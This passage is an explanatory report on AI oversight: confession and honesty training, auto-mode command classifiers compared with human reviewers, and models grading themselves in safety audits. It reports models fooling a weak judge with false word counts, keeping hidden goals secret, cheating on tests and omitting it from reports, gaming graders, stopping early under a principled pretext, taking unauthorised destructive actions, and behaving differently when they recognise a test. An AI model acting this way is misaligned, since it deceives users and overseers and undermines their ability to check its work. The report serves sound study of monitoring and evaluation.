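OpenAI tested this argument by training a model on tasks with word-count rules, such as the letter described above. The researchers deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with false word counts, so the judge became less accurate at spotting failures in the answers. The confessions improved anyway, until the model admitted nearly every failure. The test favoured confessions, though, because even a judge that counts badly can confirm a miscount when the model points to the sentence where it occurs.

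With subtler failures, hiding the problem could earn more reward than reporting it. Suppose a model tampers with a measurement so subtly that the judge notices only 1% of the time, and the true explanation is so complicated that the judge rejects it 10% of the time. A report of no problems then earns the reward 99% of the time, and an honest report earns it 90% of the time. Training would favour saying nothing, or admitting a trivial flaw instead of the serious one.

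The argument also assumes that the model knows it has failed. According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This is reassuring about deception but doesn't help a user who needs to know whether the work is right. The command-line agents described earlier often found no error in solutions that were wrong. If asked to confess in those cases, an honest agent would still report that it had succeeded.

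Confessions can help with ambiguous instructions, since the model has to list its doubts even if it can't resolve them. They help less with kinds of failure nobody anticipated. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may answer the form's questions honestly without mentioning a problem the form doesn't cover.

### Teaching honesty with simple questions

Two other projects from late 2025 tested models that had a reason to lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a false answer. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly.

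The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a second goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and instructed it to keep that goal secret. When asked about hidden goals, the original model always denied having one. The trained model admitted it almost every time and rarely made false admissions, for an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

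Disobedience may explain part of this, since the model had to break the instruction to keep its goal secret in order to answer honestly. In a separate test of conflicting instructions, training reduced the model's compliance with the developer's instructions from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues also note that the secret goals were written in the prompt. A model that had acquired a goal in training might not be able to describe it.

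The training seems to work only if the model learns both to give the false answers and to admit them. When the researchers trained it on the admissions alone, it revealed no details of its secret goals. But a model that practises giving false answers becomes less reliable. In a 2026 follow-up, *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li gave models factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 could answer. A model trained with the 2025 recipe got 43% of them wrong, compared with 9% for the original.

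Chaurasia and colleagues tried to avoid this by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 made naturally instead of false answers it would never have given. The error rate fell to 11%, but the honesty carried over much less well to other situations. One explanation is that a model usually believes its natural mistakes, so calling them false isn't an honest report of what it believes. However, mistakes the model made often worked about as well as mistakes it made rarely, which counts against a simple version of this explanation. The original method may therefore suit a separate copy of the model that only answers questions about another copy's work. Li and colleagues found this arrangement less effective, though still much better than questioning the original model.

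Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested many methods for making models honest and detecting their lies, using 32 models that researchers had made dishonest in various ways. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, training on honest replies to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and better prompts raised it to 65%. Asking a model whether its own statement was true separated lies from truths with an AUROC of 0.82, which honesty training raised only to 0.88.

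Later studies also give limited support for special training. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), honesty training helped one censored model classify its own answers but didn't help another. Research Anthropic published in 2026 found that models trained to detect lies barely beat untrained ones on new kinds of lie. The scores are also hard to interpret, because a test may count a false belief as a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

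### More honest or only more thorough

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic carried out the study by Wang and colleagues, says self-report training could work in two ways. It could correct a model's tendency to lie, or it could create a special output in which the model is honest even if its ordinary answers aren't. He sees good evidence for the first, as long as the model would otherwise have lied in the training examples. The evidence for the second is weaker. His group also trained the model to use a special honest output, which worked no better than making the model more honest in general.

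OpenAI's method relies on such an output, but Marks doubts that the published results show an increase in honesty. Before the training, GPT-5 Thinking already confessed well, and the evaluations gave it reasons to misbehave but no clear reason to lie about it afterwards. OpenAI's researchers also found no deliberate omissions when they examined the model's failed confessions from before the training. Marks therefore suspects that the training made the confessions more thorough.

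The researchers accept that this may be part of the explanation. They don't think the model merely learned the training judge's preferences, because they scored the evaluations with different, more specific questions. The experiment with the weak judge is their best evidence of something more, but it lacked a comparison run without the confession reward. A model that has just learned a trick might get better at recognising it even without that reward. A clearer test would use situations where the untrained model lies in its confession.

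Thoroughness may be nearly as valuable to a user as honesty. The difference between the two matters more if developers want to rely on confessions from a future model that has something to hide.

### When training doesn't reward the report

Studies from 2026 suggest that honest reporting is easily lost if training rewards only the result. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that had learned to admit failure on arithmetic puzzles. They then trained 20 copies of it with the same procedure, rewarding only correct solutions. The copies solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

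Chance events late in training could greatly change how often a model admitted its failures. In the most extreme of eight tests, researchers saved a half-trained model and continued its training ten times, changing only the random choices that determined its later answers. The final models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. A developer who tests self-reports after one training run therefore can't assume that the next run will give the same result. The spread was much smaller in some other families of small models, and it isn't known how common the problem is in commercial systems.

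Feng and colleagues roughly halved the spread by penalizing the model for drifting from the original model on failed answers, although the small model then solved fewer puzzles. Rewarding the model directly for admitting failures is simpler, but it works only while the model still admits some, because training can't reward something the model never does.

The size of the reward for reporting bugs also matters. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small coding model initially flagged 66% of buggy programs. When the rewards favoured approval, it soon flagged none. When they strongly favoured reporting bugs, it flagged 93%, but the share of correct programs it recognised as correct fell from 80% to 45%.

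Agents can also recognise a problem and leave it out of their report. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 cases in which agents cheated on programming tasks. In 97% of them, the agent's reasoning showed that it recognised the conflict between the test and the specification. Many of the reports still omitted the conflict or were misleading, and others used neutral terms such as "compatibility value" for code that existed only to pass a test. Confession training could plausibly bring these failures to light, unlike failures that a model doesn't notice.

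Some developers separate the part of a model that reports failures from the part that writes answers, or check the model's reports. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an add-on to the model to report honestly. The add-on stays off while the model writes its answer, so training it can't change the answers. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) compares an agent's report with a digitally signed record of the test run. In one trial, a small model failed all three attempts at a task and reported failure in two of them, which the record confirmed. Such a record can also expose a failure that the agent mistook for a success.

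## Human review compared with automated review

A self-report comes after the work is done, but a coding agent can also ask the user for permission before a risky step. Some developers now let a model make most of these permission decisions, so researchers can compare people and models on the same ones. Whether people or models do better depends heavily on the decision. A model was far better than people at stopping dangerous commands, while experienced researchers were better than any tested model at predicting which research proposals their colleagues would prefer.

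### From approval prompts to auto mode

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and that asking for approval this way leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts. It treats actions in three ways:

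1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. A separate model, the classifier, reviews everything else, including commands to the operating system and requests to websites.

The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. It reasons at length and decides again only if it flags the action. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the commands' output. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. When the researchers included both the explanations and the output, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went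 beyond what users had authorised.

Anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one incident at the company, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block the deletion because the job might belong to someone else. The agent then receives the reason for the block and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over the approvals.

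In auto mode, the user therefore steps in when the classifier repeatedly rejects commands, not when it is unsure. The user never reviews a dangerous command that the classifier wrongly approves. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking trial, by contrast, people judged the sentences on which the AI was least confident.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond the user's wishes:

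| | Ordinary actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets more unauthorised actions through. There were only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the researchers examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history, but the user would know at once whether they had meant that.

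### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct comparison of human and automated review. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

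The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier caught 937, or 89.0%. The published figures also show how far their catches overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the person and the classifier allowed it, the two together would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. That catch rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the classifier's alone and 76 points higher than the person's alone.

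Human testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5.2% of those it missed, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6. That would have raised the combined total only slightly, to about 90.5% of the commands, because the testers caught so few of any kind.

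This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way alongside the classifier. They might read more carefully if they saw fewer prompts, or less carefully if they knew a model had already approved the command. The study didn't test people and the classifier together.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain the fall, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

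Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because people missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have been unfamiliar with the code, uninterested in protecting it, or already used to approving such prompts in their own work.

### Weighing the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if its agent can work for longer without interruption. It published the results in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans. A slight bias in the set-up couldn't explain a gap of 75 points, but the choice of commands could have affected the result a great deal. The classifier works from more than twenty written rules about what to block, and it would have an advantage if the test commands were typical violations of those rules. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the testers saw. If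 there were only a handful, the 1,053 verdicts are much weaker evidence about the classifier than verdicts on 1,053 different commands would be.

The article also gives no false alarm rate for either side of the experiment. But only 0.4% of ordinary actions were blocked in the earlier test, so the classifier is unlikely to have reached 89% by refusing nearly everything.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing to lose, so a developer who might lose a week's work could be more careful than they were. But people who know they are being evaluated may pay more attention than usual.

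Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, in which users did have something at stake. For sessions that its safety system had flagged, a model rated how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live company database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

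This supports the experiment, but users chose which mode to work in, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Also, by June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt even in manual mode, so some of the harm in the manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody reviewed.

The experiment's most important limit is that it tested only whether reviewers could recognise clearly dangerous commands. A reviewer can do this without knowing much about what the user wants, so a model with written rules should do it well. The experiment wasn't designed to test judgements about consent, which are the classifier's known weakness. Some of the 52 unauthorised actions in the earlier test came from sessions in which an employee had refused permission, so attentive users do stop some unauthorised actions.

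Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to carry out an individual action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. The rates don't prove it, because approving 97% of actions is correct if 97% of them are safe, and users may reject a reasonable plan just because they would prefer another approach. Still, users are well placed to judge whether a plan matches what they want.

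It would make sense for people to review an agent's plans while a classifier reviews its commands, though the agent may not follow its plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. A user who does this may approve a good plan and then overlook a bad way of carrying it out.

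Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment gives little support for this advice if users review these changes through the same rapid succession of prompts. The advice is more reasonable if such changes are rare and users take time over each one.

### Judging research proposals

Whether a command will destroy data is usually a matter of fact. The quality of a research proposal is much harder to establish. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well models predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. They had no objective answers to score against, so they built the test from human judgements:

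1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions.
2. Ten researchers took part, four for each question. Working alone, they scored the proposals from 1 to 5.
3. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

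Human performance on this test was estimated by comparing each preference with the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. The scores matched the preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Nearly all the models were within the range expected from guessing.

Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the test is weak evidence of which models are better. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, though the human estimate is similarly uncertain. Baig and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

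Some of the models' errors had little to do with research judgement. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Since it scored 60% overall, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, well below chance. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. More reasoning also helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

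The 77% figure makes people look more accurate than they are. An answer counted as correct if it matched one researcher's preference, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. The test also included only pairs on which that researcher had a strong opinion. Without that selection, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected in a comment that neither the researchers nor the model had enough to work with, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model couldn't search the web.

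The studies of commands and proposals differ in how people worked as well as in what they judged. The researchers in TASTE were specialists who read each proposal for several minutes, discussed their disagreements and rated their confidence. They agreed clearly more often than chance only when they had discussed a proposal and were very confident in their judgements. The testers in the command study judged each command in the middle of another task, with no sign that it mattered more than the one before. They might have done much better with some of the researchers' advantages.

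### The case that oversight fails by design

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that human oversight often fails because the person lacks the means to do the job. They list four requirements: the person must know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, have control over it, and be able to step in on time. In the systems they observed, developers mostly provided ways to step in, such as approval prompts and pause buttons, though a pause button is of little use if the person can't tell when to press it.

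The evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the results passed the laboratory's automated check. The team found the mistake only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

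A better program could have caught this mistake, but someone would first have had to think of checking for it. The researchers could recognise the shortcut as wrong because they knew how scientists in their field should do the analysis. Human review added something here, but these people were examining the agent's work as part of their own research. A user who had asked for a quick result might well have accepted the agent's answer.

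Even an expert can miss a mistake that leaves the output looking normal. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher checked a graph to see whether the left and right legs alternated, as they should in a walking fly. But the legs on the graph can still alternate when every label is attached to the wrong video frame. An agent can make this mistake if it overlooks that one programming language used in the laboratory numbers items from zero and another from one.

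Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. They propose selecting what the reviewer sees, for example by letting a user click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also want employers to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. Without these, a reviewer can become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

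Passi and Singh don't test these remedies, and evidence from one laboratory can't establish how often human review fails. They also claim that human oversight will always be necessary because agents will always make some mistakes. Something has to catch those mistakes, but it doesn't follow that a person will do so better than another model.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has three steps:

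1. People who leave a task to an agent practise it less, so they gradually lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes.
2. Long periods of approving an agent's work tire them, and they start to approve it without much thought.
3. If developers train agents on those approvals, agents learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next review worse.

The first step is a problem Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, that automation leaves human operators least prepared for the rare emergencies when they are needed most. The third step is reward hacking where a person judges the output.

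The evidence for these steps is uneven. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports the second step, but a single session can't show whether people lose skills over months. For evidence of long-term skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and on developers' own accounts. They present the training loop as a possibility, not as something researchers have observed in a deployed agent.

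Their proposals address different parts of the problem:

| Change | How it works | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Committing first | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's | Being swayed by the agent's answer |
| Batch review | The agent finishes a unit of work, and the reviewer examines it as a whole | Constant interruptions |
| Planted errors | The employer inserts known mistakes to see whether reviewers catch them | Declining attention that nobody notices |
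| Breaks and rotation | Reviewers stop or change tasks regularly | Fatigue |
| Unaided practice | Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI | Loss of skill |
| Separate roles | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work | Pressure to approve |

Anthropic's results suggest that even if breaks kept every reviewer as alert as testers were early in a session, people would catch only about 17% of dangerous commands. Changing what reviewers look at could probably help more. Batch review lets them judge related changes together, but it comes too late for actions the agent can't undo. It would work best if a classifier stopped those actions beforehand.

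Planted errors would be useful whichever design an employer chose, because they measure how well its own reviewers perform. The experiment with 1,053 testers used much the same method. Since 86% of those testers missed the error, one miss does not suggest that a reviewer is unusually careless, and an employer would need many such tests to compare reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance.

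They respond to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that judging a web page is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. The second objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that an explanation can itself be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. The trial by Jain and colleagues supports this reply, because raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse on the sentences the AI had misjudged. The third objection is that better-aligned models won't need human oversight. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on human ratings depends on the same tired reviewers.

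None of these replies fully answers the challenge from auto mode, that an imperfect model may already be a better reviewer than an imperfect person. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks as a supplement to human review, for properties that don't require judgement. Anthropic's classifier goes further, since it has to judge what the user authorised. But its mistakes about consent suggest that the user's authority on what they meant is a better reason to keep people involved than their ability to spot danger.

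Anthropic and its critics agree that a stream of approval prompts works badly. Anthropic's solution is to remove most of them, while the critics want to redesign the reviewer's job. The experiment doesn't show which approach is better, because it compared the classifier with the kind of human review that the critics also consider inadequate. A fairer test would include rested reviewers who know the code, see related changes together and have time to examine them.

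Such a test would also be relevant to auto mode, because after repeated blocks it hands control back to a user who may not have followed the work for an hour. This is the situation Bainbridge described, except that the agent has stopped, so the user has time to find out what it was trying to do.

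## Models that help to test themselves for safety

Before a company releases a model, it has to test how the model behaves, including whether the model takes the kind of unauthorised action that auto mode tries to block. It usually publishes the results in a system card, a report on how it tested the model. Because these tests can produce more transcripts than people have time to read, developers use models for much of the work, sometimes including the one being tested.

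| Role | What the model does | How a mistake could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing test software | Fixes the programs that run and score the tests | A faulty fix changes every score the program produces |
| Running conversations | Sets up situations and plays the users and tools | Behaviour that it never provokes is missing from the results |
| Grading transcripts | Reads the conversations and scores them | Misconduct that it overlooks or excuses counts as good behaviour |
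| Reviewing the assessment | Compares the written report with the evidence | A misleading report gains an apparent endorsement |

The cases below all come from Anthropic, which doesn't mean that it relies on its models more than other developers do.

### Repairing the test software

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend, could influence the software that measures its abilities.

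A model could also distort the results by accident. Suppose a test runs an agent 100 times to see whether it deletes files without permission. A network fault ends 40 of the runs before the agent reaches the files, and the agent deletes them in 6 of the other 60, or 10% of the completed runs. If a model helping with the test records the interrupted runs as "no deletion", the reported rate will be 6%. Even an honest team may miss this mistake, because people are more likely to look for a bug when a result is surprisingly bad than when it is good.

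Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk from Opus 4.6 was small. It believed that its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, since that finding may rely in part on tests that the model helped to repair. Neither reason covers ordinary mistakes, though Anthropic did warn that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

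*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical analysis of the card, objects that Anthropic acknowledged the circularity without resolving it. Anthropic said only that it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations. As a safeguard, developers could keep a set of transcripts that people have already scored, including some interrupted runs, and rescore them after every repair. This would take little work and catch many faulty changes to the scoring, whether a model or a person made them.

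### Running and grading the conversations

Much of Anthropic's evidence about a model's conduct comes from what it calls an automated behavioural audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the procedure:

1. Anthropic draws up about 1,150 descriptions of situations, most of them written by people. They range from routine requests to opportunities for serious misconduct.
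2. An investigator model acts out each situation. It writes the instructions, plays the user and makes up the results of tools, and it can rewind the conversation to try a different approach.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores the tested model on several dozen qualities, such as deception and recklessness.

To reduce the risk that a model would grade its own outputs favourably, Anthropic had always used an older Claude model as the investigator, with some of its safety restrictions removed. But Mythos Preview was far better than older models at provoking worrying behaviour in realistic situations, so an audit without it would have been less thorough. Anthropic therefore ran the audit twice, once with Opus 4.6 as both investigator and judge, and once with Mythos Preview in both roles, testing and grading itself. The published scores are averages of the two runs.

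The two runs differed in detail but gave similar overall comparisons between models, and Anthropic saw no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself. No measure showed Mythos Preview as significantly worse than an older model in one run and significantly better in the other. This is evidence against large biases, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones, which could make a significant improvement appear in only one run.

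The investigator and the judge also changed together between runs, so two opposite effects could cancel out. Suppose the older investigator provokes misconduct in 8 of 100 conversations, and its judge flags all 8. The newer investigator provokes misconduct in 12 of 100, but its judge misses 4 of them. Both runs report 8%, even though the newer judge is too lenient. Having each judge score both sets of transcripts would separate the two effects.

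Even a perfect judge can only score behaviour that the investigator provokes. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing an early version of Mythos Preview for signs of misalignment before most staff could use it as an agent. The most concerning behaviours emerged only later, when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic said this was partly because the automated investigator found it hard to fake very long sessions, and partly because many of the worst behaviours were too rare to appear in a small number of transcripts. The short deadline also encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures.

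The tested model may also recognise that a situation is artificial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model very consistently rated transcripts of real work inside the company as more realistic than test transcripts. The exception was one narrow group of tests that used real software on an isolated computer. A model that can tell the difference might behave better in tests than in real use.

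In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines how Anthropic measured this in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. An investigator model used tools that read the tested model's internal activity, and a judge model scored the investigator's findings. The judge concluded that in 43% of the audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and this had affected a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

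cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit's scores. The 43% is also uncertain, because it depends on a judge model correctly interpreting another model's internal activity.

### Testing the judges for self-preference

Anthropic also tests whether Claude models favour transcripts when told that another Claude model produced them. A small Claude model carries out a set of tasks, sometimes doing something unacceptable such as giving itself extra permissions. The model being tested then acts as a judge and scores the transcripts for safety from 0 to 10. Anthropic tells the judge either that Claude produced them or that another company's model did, and compares the average scores. Anthropic repeats the test with and without reminding the judge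 that it is Claude, and with and without reasoning before the score.

| Judge | Extra points for transcripts labelled as Claude's |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | A measurable amount, especially after a reminder that it is Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A noticeable amount in three of the four versions |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 |
| Early version of Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1, not statistically significant |
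| Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None measurable in any version |

Even a bias of 0.4 is small on a ten-point scale, as Anthropic points out, but it could reverse a true difference of 0.3 between two models. Opus 4.7, the model with that bias, supplied half of the scores in the audit of Opus 4.8, although in a version without the usual safety restrictions. Mythos Preview supplied the other half. A general preference for Claude would have little effect on a comparison between two Claude models, since both would benefit. It would have more effect on their absolute scores and on comparisons with other companies' models.

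The test measures only the effect of the label. Anthropic used transcripts from a model that wasn't among the judges, so that no judge could recognise its own work. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the test doesn't cover cases like the Mythos Preview audit, where the judge read transcripts that a copy of itself had produced. The research on self-preference described earlier suggests that a model may recognise and favour its own text without any label. The comparison of the two audit runs has its own weaknesses, but it is therefore better evidence about that risk than the label test.

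### Reviewing the written assessment

Anthropic also had a related model, Mythos Preview, review the part of Opus 4.8's system card about alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Mythos Preview received a near-final draft and access to many of Anthropic's internal chat channels, which contained most of the staff's discussion of the tests. It could also send other agents to look into particular questions.

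Anthropic asked Mythos Preview whether the draft misrepresented those discussions or left out important concerns. It also asked for a short opinion it could publish, without commercially sensitive information or details that could help people misuse the model. Staff had to tell Mythos Preview not to read earlier reviews, because without that instruction it had found its review of the Opus 4.7 card and written a very similar one.

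The published review calls the draft broadly accurate and candid, and ends: "We found no false statements and no evidence of bad-faith omission." It raises three points:

- **Guessing what graders want.** In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had reasoned about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. The draft concluded that this hadn't affected the model's outward behaviour. The reviewer wanted a clearer acknowledgement that "no evaluation specifically tests for training-gaming".
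- **Giving up early.** Staff had noticed "the model stopping early and framing this as a principled limitation", and evidence from inside the model suggested that it was aware of taking a shortcut. The reviewer thought the draft should connect these two findings more explicitly.
- **An unconfirmed claim.** The reviewer recommended checking that a statement about transcripts from late in training was based on the version of the model that Anthropic released, across the relevant kinds of task.

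Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming, but didn't mention the other two points in its reply. The card still lists as a key finding that the guessing about graders didn't lead to more unwanted behaviour, without the qualification the reviewer had asked for. That qualification is in the review, which doesn't appear to have changed the card's conclusion.

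The first objection usefully identifies a gap in the evidence that readers could easily miss. The endorsement deserves less weight because Mythos Preview compared the draft mainly with Anthropic staff's discussions. It could detect a concern that the draft omitted, but would probably miss a mistake that all the staff shared. For example, if a faulty grader had misled everyone, the draft would still match the discussions.

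A test from the same card also gives reason to doubt the reviewer's candour about other work. Anthropic showed models unsuccessful coding sessions as if the models had run them, and asked for a summary. Mythos Preview failed to mention important problems 27.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also describes this as a five-fold difference, which would put Mythos Preview nearer 18%. Reviewing somebody else's report against internal records is a different task, and Anthropic explicitly asked the reviewer to look for omissions, so the rate may not carry over. A better test would be to plant a few false or misleading statements in a draft and count how many the reviewer finds.

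Anthropic has continued the practice. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* and its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 both include a review by Claude.

### When the judges come from one family

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that most of the card is "Claude evaluating Claude", with little or no human supervision. He also reports that the forecaster Peter Wildeford counted this among his main concerns about the release.

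Besides self-preference, another problem is that related models may share assumptions about what counts as misconduct. Anthropic trains its Claude models towards the values in a single document, which it calls a constitution. Suppose these models all learned that an agent may delete old files that look unimportant without asking permission. Every Claude judge would then approve transcripts in which an agent did this. The judges would agree with one another and be just as lenient with another company's model, so the label test would find no bias.

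Judges from other companies are less likely to share such an assumption. Anthropic included some when it tested an early version of Mythos Preview with Petri, its public tool for automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran the conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each scored them. Across 362 investigations per model, Mythos Preview scored best or close to best on the measures of safety and healthy engagement with users.

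The Petri test averaged scores from three judges, only one of which was a Claude model, so it is better evidence than agreement between two Claude judges. If the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview 0.6 points too favourably and the other two were unbiased, the average would move by only 0.2 points. But Anthropic published only the average, so readers can't check whether the Claude judge was more lenient than the others. The test also used a smaller set of situations, with simulated users and tools, and covered only six main measures.

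People can also read the transcripts. For Opus 4.8, the tests produced tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts, and Anthropic's experts inspected "hundreds or thousands" of them. The whole assessment took over a hundred hours of expert time. If the experts had spent 100 hours just reading 1,000 transcripts, they would have had six minutes for each.

How much this reading can reveal depends on how the experts choose the transcripts. If judge models choose them, people can correct false alarms but will rarely see misconduct that the judges missed. A random sample avoids this problem but is unlikely to include rare behaviour. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts has a 63% chance of including at least one example of behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 transcripts, but only about a 10% chance if it occurs once in 10,000. Anthropic chose transcripts by several methods, which is sensible because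 each method can miss different problems.

Anthropic's review of training divided the work in a similar way. Tools based on Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts of Opus 4.8 and rated how concerning each summary was. Researchers then read some of the summaries and the related transcripts. This process uncovered the guessing about graders, which shows that a related model can detect some problems that its developer would rather not find. It is unclear how many it misses, because nobody has counted the problems in the transcripts that the tools did not flag.

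### Outside evaluators

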